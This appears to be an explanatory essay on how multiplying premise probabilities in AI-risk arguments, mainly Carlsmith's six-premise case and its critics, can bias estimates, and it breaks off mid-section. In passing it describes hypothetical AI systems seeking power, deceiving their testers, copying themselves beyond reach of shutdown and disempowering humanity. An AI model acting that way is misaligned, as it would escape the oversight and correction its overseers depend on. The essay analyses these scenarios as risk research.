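# Does Treating the Premises of an AI Risk Argument as Independent Make the Estimate Too Low or Too High?

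## How a chain of premises becomes one probability, and where independence enters

Many authors estimate the risk from advanced artificial intelligence by splitting the argument for catastrophe into premises, giving each premise a probability and combining these into one figure, usually by multiplying. The method is appealing because few people have a settled opinion on the chance that AI ruins humanity's future, but many have views on narrower questions, such as how soon very capable systems will arrive or whether companies would release a system they could not control. The premises of an argument about AI are connected, so multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Writers disagree about whether ignoring these connections makes an estimate too low or too high, and some hold that careful estimates already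 account for them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. And their picture of the world is good enough to show them what gaining power over people would achieve. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and in April 2021 he scored them as follows:

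1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 percent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them: 65 percent.
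5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly a drastic loss in the value that humanity's future could have had: 95 percent.

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith reported as about 5 percent. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all the premises.

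In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall figure had risen above 10 percent, but he did not update the premise scores, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed. The structure of the argument is still in use. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press volume (*Shorter version of report on existential risk*), and Thorstad (2026), in a critique of the argument titled *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still took the six premises as "a leading formulation" of it.

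A catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity and not because of strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore called his estimate a lower bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for other routes. It gives the total risk as the probability of an existential outcome that comes with a specified catastrophe, plus the probability of one that comes without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Leaving out the second term always makes the estimate too low, whereas mishandling dependence between premises affects only the first term and can make the estimate too low or too high.

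### Marginal and conditional probability

The marginal probability of a premise is its probability taken alone, with nothing else supposed. Its conditional probability is its probability on the supposition that the earlier premises are true. For two premises A and B, the notation P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A. To find it, keep only the futures in which A holds and ask in what share of them B holds too:

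$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Multiplying both sides by P(A) shows that the probability of both premises is P(A) × P(B | A). The same step, repeated for each further premise, produces the chain rule, which for six premises reads:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and} \ldots \text{and } A_6) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times \cdots \times P(A_6 \mid A_1, \ldots, A_5)$$

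This identity follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any premises, however they are connected. Each factor must be conditional on *all* the earlier premises, and informal statements of the method often leave this out. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's draft, one forecaster recommended the method and described it as attending to P(B | A), P(C | B) and so on. Taken literally, P(C | B) omits A, which is safe only if A doesn't change the probability of C once B is given.

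Two premises are independent if supposing one is true doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The marginal probability P(B) can replace the conditional probability P(B | A) only in that case. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives the naive product, which is generally wrong unless the premises are independent.

Marginal probabilities alone do not determine which case applies. Potyka (2018), in *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)*, studies how to attach degrees of belief to networks of arguments. He groups together all the probability distributions that agree on the probability of each individual argument. Distributions in the same group can still differ completely in the probability that the arguments are true together. Multiplying the marginal probabilities selects one distribution from the group. Potyka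 also examines the principle of maximum entropy, a common rule for choosing a distribution when no other information is available, which favours the one that adds the least information. He notes that when the only constraints concern single arguments, this rule amounts to strong independence assumptions and can give counterintuitive results.

### One pair of premises, worked three times

Take two premises that compress the middle of Carlsmith's argument. A is "alignment is hard", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. B is "a developer deploys an unsafe system". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marginal probability of A is 50 percent and that of B is 40 percent. These probabilities stay the same throughout, and only the connection between the premises varies.

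Suppose alignment is hard in fifty of a hundred equally likely futures, and a developer deploys an unsafe system in forty. If the difficulty of alignment doesn't affect what developers deploy, twenty of those forty will be futures where alignment is hard and twenty will be futures where it is easy. Both premises are then true in twenty futures, so the naive product, 50 percent times 40 percent, gives the correct probability of 20 percent.

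Now suppose that hard alignment makes unsafe deployment more likely, because more of the available systems are unsafe and their faults are harder to find. Thirty of the forty futures with unsafe deployment are now hard ones and ten are easy ones, so P(B | A) is 60 percent. The premises are positively dependent, meaning that each is more likely if the other is true. The naive product is still 20 percent, which is too low, because both premises are true in 30 percent of futures.

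The premises could also be negatively dependent, meaning that B is less likely when A is true. If alignment is hard, early signs of the difficulty might frighten developers into holding back, while if it is easy, they might grow careless and release something they never properly checked. Then, of the forty futures in which B is true, ten might be hard and thirty easy. P(B | A) would be 20 percent, both premises would be true in only ten futures, and the naive product would be too high.

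| How the premises are connected | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | P(B) | Both true | Naive product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive dependence | 60% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Negative dependence | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The probability that both premises are true is three times as high in the second row as in the third, although each premise on its own has the same probability in both rows. Stronger dependence between the premises would widen the gap.

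A decomposition can also list the safeguards that would have to fail. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) comments on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that uses a related model. Grossi argues that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the safeguards make disaster more probable than it first appears.

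### Where independence gets in

Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities, not marginal ones. Each score after the first is conditional on the premises before it. For example, the score for alignment difficulty is conditional on APS systems being feasible and the incentives being strong, and the score for high-impact failures is conditional on alignment difficulty as well. His 5 percent therefore formally assumes no independence. By the chain rule, if each score really is the conditional probability it is labeled as, the product is exactly the probability that all six premises are true, however they depend on one another.

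His reasons show that he conditioned on the earlier premises. He wrote that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" if we assume strong incentives and difficult alignment. He still left a 35 percent chance that this premise is false, partly because he expected warning shots, which are visible, contained incidents early enough to prompt a response. So his estimate for this one premise already includes both the increase from the earlier premises and the decrease from the caution that trouble might provoke.

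An appendix to the report lets us measure one of these connections. There Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises instead of six, leaving out the one about incentives, and lowered his probability for alignment difficulty from 40 percent to 35. He explained that without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. If incentives are strong in 80 percent of the futures where APS systems are feasible, and alignment difficulty holds in 40 percent of those, then an average of 35 percent requires that it hold in only 15 percent of the futures where incentives are weak. That is strong positive dependence, and Carlsmith's six-premise product accounts for it by using the 40 percent figure, which assumes strong incentives. Using 35 percent instead would have lowered the product from 5.1 percent to 4.5.

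The scores are too coarse to show errors this small. The probabilities in the three-premise version multiply to a little under 4.6 percent. Strictly, the result should be no lower than that of the six-premise version, since it assumes less, but Carlsmith rounded both to about 5 percent.

The estimate can go wrong when a probability labelled conditional is not fully conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith himself warned that a scorer may find it hard to imagine really updating on those premises, so that they "get treated as less correlated than they are". This is under-conditioning. For example, someone who scores the premise about disempowerment has to suppose that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then revise their views of regulators, companies and the state of the science to fit that world. A person who supposes the damage but keeps today's opinion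 of the regulators has conditioned on only part of the premise.

A weighted average makes the effect exact. Let w be the extent to which a scorer slips back towards the marginal probability, with 0 for perfect conditioning and 1 for none:

$$\text{score for } B = (1 - w) \times P(B \mid A) + w \times P(B)$$

In the two-premise example, let w be one half. Under positive dependence, the scorer writes 50 percent where the true conditional probability is 60, so the product is 25 percent instead of 30. Under negative dependence, the scorer writes 30 percent where the true value is 20, so the product is 15 percent instead of 10. The lapse therefore makes the estimate too low when the dependence is positive and too high when it is negative. The size of the error depends on the strength of the dependence and on how far the scorer slipped. If the premises are independent, the lapse does not change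 the estimate.

Under-conditioning is hard to detect in a particular case. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers who put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, commented under *Reviews of is power seeking AI an existential risk* that his probabilities implied a total of 0.4 percent, but that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Conditioning too little on positively dependent premises could explain the gap, but so could a reluctance to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the product more as the list grows. His direct guess may also have been less accurate than the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "multiple-stage fallacy", for the misleadingly low figure that comes from listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities, covers both biases.

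Readers can introduce the error even if the original scorer avoided it. Thorstad reproduces Carlsmith's argument but says in a footnote that he treats the premises as unconditional claims. This does not affect his own argument, which contests the support for particular premises, but anyone who scored the reworded premises and multiplied the scores would make the error. For example, "this power-seeking will disempower humanity by 2070" already requires powerful systems, misalignment and deployment, so on Carlsmith's numbers its unconditional probability is not far above 5 percent. Multiplying that by the scores for the earlier premises would count the same doubts twice.

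A more tempting mistake is to change one score without reconsidering the others. Carlsmith encouraged readers with different forecasts of AI progress to replace his 65 percent for feasibility with their own number. Using 90 percent gives a total of about 7 percent, and even 100 percent gives only 8, because the other five scores multiply to 7.9 percent. But those scores reflect Carlsmith's view of when the systems will arrive. His 40 percent for alignment difficulty takes into account that, as he put it, "50 years is a long time to make progress". A reader who chose 90 percent because they expect APS systems within a decade expects far less time than that. If this reader also raised alignment difficulty to 55 percent, the total would be nearly 10 percent. A reader who thinks that systems arriving soon would resemble today's and be easier to study might lower it instead.

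The same question applies to revisions of later premises. Rohin Shah, summarising the report in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 percent with his own numbers, then decided he had underrated the premise about high-impact failures and moved to about 4 percent. He attributed his difference from Carlsmith mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies. Remedies affect both whether failures cause a trillion dollars of damage and whether that damage then grows into disempowerment. Raising the probability of high-impact failures alone is sound only if the reason for raising it has no bearing on what happens afterwards.

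Independence can also enter when each premise is given a range instead of a single probability. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a prize contest, put the best estimate at about 1.6 percent and argued that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Sampling from such ranges by drawing a value for each premise separately, thousands of times, assumes that errors in the estimates are unrelated. Carlsmith also tried sampling from ranges, and cautioned that the exercise "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations".

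### Agreement between scorers is something else

Dependence is a relation between the events that the premises describe, and it is easy to confuse with patterns in what different people say about them. If ten forecasters all give 50 percent to "alignment is hard" and 40 percent to "a developer deploys an unsafe system", every row of the table above is still possible. If people who score one premise high tend to score the others high, that doesn't settle whether the events are dependent either, because the correlation is across people and may come from temperament or from the company they keep.

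Averaging people's estimates can make premises dependent even when each person considers them independent. Suppose a pessimist gives 80 percent to each of two premises, that alignment is hard and that there will be an unsafe deployment, while an optimist gives each 20 percent. If both treat the premises as independent, the pessimist's probability that both are true is 64 percent and the optimist's is 4 percent, which average to 34 percent. Averaging the scores for each premise first gives 50 percent for each, and multiplying those gives 25 percent. Someone who thinks the pessimist and the optimist equally likely to be right should hold 34 percent, and for that person the premises are positively dependent. Learning that alignment is hard would be evidence that the pessimist is right, and should raise that person's probability of an unsafe deployment from 50 to 68 percent.

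## The case that multiplying makes the risk look too small

Critics of multiplied estimates think that people who assign probabilities to the premises of a long argument seldom adjust the later ones enough when they suppose the earlier premises are true. These critics regard the premises about AI as positively dependent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others more likely, so they expect the product to be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this error in 2016 as part of the multiple-stage fallacy, using an example from American politics. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leading members are among the most pessimistic writers on AI.

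### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints part of his account of a late stage, when Silver expected the party to go to great lengths to avoid nominating Trump because he was neither a dependable Republican nor popular enough to win in November. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2.

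Trump won the nomination, but one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 2 percent, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty. The weakness is the 50 percent that Silver gave for the later stages. Those probabilities should describe a candidate who has already survived the earlier stages, and such a candidate would have been far stronger than Trump looked in August 2015. A rival forecaster made a similar point in Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, arguing that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to tilt in his favour. Silver's estimate rose slowly. Business Insider, in *NATE SILVER*, recalled that he later put Trump's odds at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", and that he did not write that Trump was going to win until six months after that.

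In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI researcher Max Harms quotes Yudkowsky's breakdown of the fallacy. According to Yudkowsky, people estimating the probability of a later stage don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome that don't require every stage on the list. And they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so multiplying enough stages can make anything look improbable.

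Critics often raise these three problems together, but only the failure to update concerns dependence. Omitted routes and middling scores would distort an estimate even if the premises were independent, so this section works out what those two contribute before turning to dependence.

### Omitted routes and middling scores

Carlsmith's first five premises can be true or false in thirty-two combinations, and a complete estimate would add up the chance of catastrophe in each. Most of the combinations contribute almost nothing, because a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI nearly always requires that the systems exist, do enormous damage and disempower people. Carlsmith made this reply in notes on a review by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The main exceptions he could think of were worlds where somebody builds dangerous systems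 without strong incentives and worlds where alignment is easy but people blunder anyway. He doubted that the two together accounted for more than half of the risk. If he is right, including the omitted routes would at most double his estimate, from about 5 percent to about 10.

Middling scores can cause a larger error. Suppose an argument has six independent premises, each with a true probability of 95 percent. Their product is 74 percent. A scorer who thinks 95 percent is immodest and gives each premise 80 percent gets 26 percent. Soares's rule of thumb is that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the result drifts towards one in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, which he reached with both six steps and three, lies between those figures. Soares worried that the estimate reflected this habit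 more than any facts about AI.

Giving each step a middling probability and multiplying lowers the estimate for whichever outcome is broken into steps. Soares showed this by listing three requirements for survival: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not offer the numbers as his own, and Carlsmith answered that survival probably does not require all three. Harms gives a more extreme example. Suppose people must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone with no particular knowledge of any one year gives each a 99 percent chance. The product is a 37 percent chance of surviving the century, or a 63 percent chance that superintelligence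 kills everyone. Middling scores make AI risk look small only because most authors list the steps to catastrophe rather than the steps to safety.

### Why early surprises should raise later scores

Too little updating is a separate problem that arises from the connections between the premises. Imagine a jar that holds a hundred jelly beans, all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Each bean has a one in three chance of being blue, so the naive product for a hundred blue beans is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The correct probability is one third, because if the first bean is blue, all the others must be too, and every factor in the chain rule after the first is 1.

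Uncertainty about which view of AI is right has a similar but milder effect, even though no single hidden fact settles all the premises about AI. Suppose a scorer is 90 percent confident in a view on which each premise of some argument has a 30 percent chance of being true, and gives the remaining 10 percent to a rival view on which each premise has a 90 percent chance. The premises are independent on both views. Initially, the probability of each premise is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 36 percent. But each premise that comes true is three times as likely on the rival view, so the scorer should become more confident in that view and raise the probability of the next premise.

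| Premise | Credence in the rival view before it | Probability of the premise, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 36% |
| Second | 25% | 45% |
| Third | 50% | 60% |

The product of the last column is 9.7 percent, whereas the naive product, 36 percent cubed, is 4.7 percent. Once all three premises have come true, the scorer should give the rival view a 75 percent probability. If three surprising things have happened, the scorer's original view was probably wrong, and it makes little sense to keep using it to score what happens next. The gap widens with longer lists. With six such premises, the correct figure is 5.4 percent and the naive product is only 0.2 percent.

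Scorers may fail to make this shift because one assumption affects several of their scores. Someone who expects technology to advance smoothly will doubt that alignment is very hard, since engineers would have time to find and fix faults. They will also doubt that misaligned systems could take over, since everyone else could keep up. If alignment then proves hard because AI abilities suddenly jumped, they should become less confident in smooth progress and raise their score for a takeover too. But it is easier to revise only the alignment forecast and keep the assumption. Beliefs about incentives work the same way. Someone who thinks commercial pressure usually defeats caution will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly, and Carlsmith's reviewers did tend to score those two premises alike.

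Even a scorer who has found and allowed for every such habit still has a reason to update, because somebody else believed the argument all along. People usually score the premises of an argument about AI risk because they disagree with someone who finds it convincing. When several of the premises come true, that is evidence that the other person understands something, even if the scorer cannot see what it is. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday. The trader's reasons may have been unrelated each day, and the losses don't improve the trader's understanding of Boeing, but they are a reason to defer to the market. Deferring is harder for the scorer of an AI argument, who has to give later premises high scores for reasons that the scorer does not share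 and may not know.

How far to defer to more confident people depends on how surprising it would be for the early premises to come true. Carlsmith illustrated this with a deliberately silly forecast that on the next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. These events are unrelated, so multiplying their separate probabilities is correct. But if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should strongly suspect that the forecaster has some uncanny foresight and take the rest of the forecast seriously. Most of the early premises about AI are much less surprising than a lottery win. Carlsmith thought that feasible APS systems and strong incentives were each more likely than not, so a world with both should not surprise him much and gives him only a weak reason to trust people who were more confident.

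Carlsmith accepted that if the first stages on a list come true, the later ones deserve more trust. Asked what might link the stages in the AI case, he suggested that Yudkowsky might be right in general, that AI progress might be fast and concentrated in few hands, or that civilisation might be generally incompetent. He also said that the difficulty of alignment seems unrelated, "in a metaphysical sense", to when the systems arrive or how well society responds. On this view, much of the dependence comes from what people know rather than from one event causing another. This dependence still raises the correct product, as it did in the example of the two rival views.

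### A result from logical induction

There is a mathematical version of the argument for deferring to a successful rival. It uses a logical inductor, a formal model of an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. The defining requirement is roughly that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking a limited stake. Let a fast procedure generate an endless series of statements ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, all of them consistent with one another and with the reasoner's starting axioms. If Pₙ is the reasoner's probability at step n, then

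$$P_n(\psi_{n+1} \mid \psi_1 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } \psi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

So however unlikely the next statement looked on its own, the reasoner becomes nearly certain of it when supposing that all the earlier ones are true. The proof relies on two properties of logical inductors. Conditioning a logical inductor on the whole series as it appears produces another logical inductor, for a theory that includes those statements among its axioms. And every logical inductor learns to give probabilities close to 1 to statements that its theory proves, as long as a fast procedure produces them. The reasoner needs only the record of earlier statements and doesn't have to know why the procedure works.

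This result supports the principle that conditional probabilities should rise along a list whose earlier items are true. It gives little help in estimating how much they should rise in an argument about AI, because it concerns what happens after indefinitely many statements and doesn't guarantee that the probability has moved much after five. It also doesn't favour pessimists, since the probabilities would rise in the same way along a list of steps by which AI development turns out well, if the first steps came true.

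### Soares's review of Carlsmith

Soares applied these criticisms to Carlsmith's report. He assigned his own probabilities to the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, giving 85 percent to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 95 percent to alignment being difficult and 95 percent to the deployed systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 77 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent. Soares took the size of the gap as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagreed about AI itself, and he did not attribute all of it to the multiple-stage fallacy.

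On feasibility, he argued that AI systems had cleared nearly all the specific hurdles, such as image recognition and the game of Go, that people had once cited as evidence that general AI was far off. On alignment, his argument required only that the problem be too hard to solve between the time the first team has a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one. He did not expect the problem to be unprecedentedly difficult, but he did expect developers under pressure to talk themselves into deploying systems with obvious faults.

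One of Soares's reasons for expecting catastrophe is that the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and the disempowerment in his fifth are positively dependent. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do that much damage without also being able to disempower humanity. Small gains in the quality of a system's reasoning can produce sudden gains in what it can do, so AI progress would pass quickly through the range between the two. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy for this view and had been considering revising his fifth premise "to reflect greater correlation" between the two outcomes. Raising that premise's probability from 40 to 60 percent would raise his total from 5.1 to 7.7 percent.

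Yet a narrow intermediate range would not by itself raise the total. Some of the futures that Carlsmith had placed in that range might move to full disempowerment, but others might move to no great damage, which would lower the probability of the fourth premise while raising that of the fifth. The total rises only to the extent that futures move towards disempowerment. This depends on how dangerous the systems are, and he and Soares already disagreed about that.

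Soares also ran a small test on himself. He guessed that scoring the six-premise version would give him a lower figure, then quickly wrote down 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. These multiply to 69 percent, eight points below his three-premise result. Half of the drop comes from an inconsistency. He gave strong incentives 100 percent, so assuming them should not have lowered his score for alignment difficulty from 95 to 90. The other half comes from scoring damage and disempowerment at 95 percent each, instead of giving catastrophe a single 95. Soares concluded that his conditional probabilities were probably not extreme enough. He thought the later scores in a list should be so close to certainty that splitting the argument into more steps would no longer lower the product.

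Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith's six scores are 90 percent likely to be right and Soares's 10 percent likely. Averaging the scores for each premise with those weights, then multiplying, gives 7.3 percent. But the four premises up to the trillion dollars of damage are together more than five times as likely on Soares's scores as on Carlsmith's. Once the reader assumes those premises are true, the weight on Soares should rise from 10 to 37 percent, which raises the averaged score for disempowerment from 46 to 61 percent. Updating the weights this way at every premise gives 11.5 percent. Both calculations use conditional scores throughout, but the lower one is wrong because it keeps the reader's confidence in each man fixed from one premise to the next.

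Carlsmith's preferred remedy is to find the factor that connects the premises and make it a premise itself. If Trump would get through six stages because he is a strong campaigner, a forecaster should first estimate the chance that he is one, then his chance of winning with and without that strength. For AI, Carlsmith suggested supposing that general AI arrives by 2070 and asking how likely it is that MIRI is right about what follows. He did not accept that three premises were too many, because he thought a reasonable person could have largely uncorrelated doubts about whether AI will arrive, whether alignment is a real problem and whether people will fail to solve it. He attributed his lower figure to greater optimism on many separate questions, from the ease of alignment to the competence of institutions, and said this optimism "adds up".

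### Five stages to 2.6 percent

A more recent estimate shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned far enough. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6 percent. He named five things that could prevent this and estimated the probability that each would succeed if the ones before it had failed.

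| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves the AI aligned | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

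He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages", and that even with misaligned agents and no warning shots he saw no guarantee that everyone would die. He also agreed with Yudkowsky about Silver that if Trump had got through three stages, he would very likely have got through them all. But he thought some arguments do have several doubtful steps, and that people who ignore this commit the conjunction fallacy, the opposite error of judging a detailed story more probable than its parts allow.

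Harms quoted this defence but did not think it was enough, because a scorer can call a stage conditional and still support its score with evidence that the condition rules out. His main example is the two alignment stages, which together reduce the running product from 90 percent to 8.1 percent. The first covers ordinary training, which relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's preferences between a model's answers determine what the training rewards. The second covers better methods and supposes that ordinary training has failed. Yet the blogger's reasons for optimism about the second stage included directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, training it in many environments and reading its written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Harms objected that the blogger had used much the same reasons for the first stage, and that they should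 lose most of their force if ordinary training has failed.

The overlap is only partial. The blogger also expected AI systems to take over much of alignment research, and he suggested building lie detectors by studying models that developers had deliberately trained to lie. Harms doubted both, arguing that people could not verify the work of an AI they did not yet trust, and that catching an AI in a lie does not make it honest. These doubts concern whether the methods would work, and the blogger could disagree with them without counting anything twice.

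A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* said the blogger had probably used "RLHF" to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of RLHF might therefore be misdirected, although another commenter thought the blogger used the term inconsistently. The concession does not weaken the charge of double counting, because if the stage for ordinary training already covers every method now in use, its failure discredits more of the list that supports the next stage.

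Harms found the same fault in the stage about defeating humanity. One of the blogger's reasons for the 20 percent was that an AI might need to run experiments that it could not keep secret. But by that stage the scorer has already assumed that nobody noticed the danger in time or that nobody managed to stop it, so the AI may have little need for secrecy. Harms also rejected the 60 percent for a shutdown because he doubted that a frightening incident would lead to a lasting worldwide ban.

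How much the double counting matters depends on how much of the blogger's optimism about better methods rests on reused reasons. If removing them cut his 70 percent to 40, his total would double to 5.2 percent. If better methods had no chance once ordinary training had failed, the total would be 8.6 percent. Correcting the double counting alone could therefore raise his estimate by a factor of about three at most, leaving it far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

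The routes to catastrophe that the argument leaves out may matter as much. The blogger separately put the chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8 percent, three times his figure for misalignment. Harms added that humanity could lose control gradually, by competing with AI systems and depending on them, and that a single hostile system might do immense harm even if the great majority were aligned.

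Harms recommended replacing the five stages with two: people might never build superintelligence, and if they do, things might turn out fine for any reason. The blogger's own scores imply a 97 percent chance that things turn out fine once somebody has built it. If those scores are properly conditional, he should be as comfortable writing 97 percent directly as reaching it in four steps. Harms was not comfortable with that number, and called anyone who puts the risk below 5 percent once superintelligence exists overconfident or uninformed. A scorer who hesitated over the 97 percent would know that something was wrong, but would have to recheck the four stages to find out whether the scores or the hesitation was mistaken.

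## The case that multiplying makes the risk look too large

A failure at one stage can frighten people into being more careful at the next. If AI systems turn out to be visibly hard to control, companies may delay releases, customers may stay away and regulators may step in. The premises are then negatively dependent, and multiplying their marginal probabilities makes the risk look too large. Critics of low estimates usually treat a failure at one stage as a sign that the next will go badly too.

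### Why difficulty might limit use

Carlsmith set out this case in detail, although he thinks the risk is serious. He pointed out that people do not necessarily use a technology unsafely just because it is hard to make safe. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, especially after the first accidents. He thought such caution became more likely as the stakes rose.

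Commercial pressure can have the same effect. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that might kill the cat. If it is hard to give such robots the right aims, probably nobody will be able to make a profitable one. Carlsmith expected self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they were common. He thought they might even be too safe, if they could have replaced worse human drivers earlier.

Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. Carlsmith cited an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. In the worst cases, the decision-makers' own lives are also at risk. Everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus, for example, has a strong reason to keep it from escaping, because it could kill them and their families.

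These pressures work best against faults that developers can find before release. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, unless a system deceived its testers. This is partly why he gave only 40 percent to his premise about alignment difficulty, which requires that unsafe systems still look attractive enough to deploy.

### Gradual progress and early notice

In a 2020 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it could cause a catastrophe. They would then "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that kept failing in the same alarming way, and they would have time to look for solutions. Garfinkel acknowledged that there were no examples of such failures yet. He also said only that people would "hopefully"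 stop, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee that they will, even if it guarantees that they notice the problem.

Rohin Shah, whose scores for Carlsmith's premises came to 3 or 4 percent, had made a similar argument in 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* summarises an interview in which he guessed that there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the people most concerned about the long-term future made no extra effort to prevent it. He called the number extremely rough and had not yet adjusted it for other researchers' views. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually enough for people to correct systems as problems appeared, and that researchers would properly fix the faults they found.

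Garfinkel relied partly on restraint by companies or governments, whereas Shah relied mainly on researchers fixing the faults. Fixing the faults lowers the risk even if every company keeps releasing systems as fast as it can. If researchers can't fix them, the risk falls only if companies hold back or governments make them. According to a summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Shah expects that if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research dramatically, the process will probably take several years, and that safety research would largely keep pace with AI abilities during that time but governance would not. Someone who shares this view should lower the probabilities of the later premises because laboratories will probably fix problems, but should not lower them much for new laws.

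### Corrective feedback loops

The same reaction could continue after release. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and stopping it. It is easy for a laboratory to shut down a system it catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but much harder to stop one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He thought it plausible that deployed systems would steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and that people would contain these incidents even as they grew more severe.

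After a serious incident, people would probably do more than fix the system responsible. Companies might recall products and tighten safety standards, and governments might pass laws or sign international agreements. A frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of system, which would seem out of the question in calmer times. Carlsmith called these reactions corrective feedback loops, because each failure changes the conditions in which developers build and release the next system.

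Carlsmith gave several precedents. High-profile nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere, a reduction he thought may well have done more harm than good. Nuclear weapons had spread less by 2021 than he thought he would have predicted in 1950. Societies have also held back from human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. Carlsmith presented this history as his impression, and only some of it bears on negative dependence. The retreat from nuclear power followed visible accidents, and an AI warning shot might lead to restraint in the same way. The refusal to clone people did not follow a disaster, so it shows that societies can refuse a technology but not that harm makes them more likely to do so.

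Competition does not always prevent this kind of restraint. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but they don't generally compete by lowering their safety standards. Carlsmith suggested that this might be because market forces, regulation and legal liability keep the minimum standard high enough.

### How caution lowers the true probability

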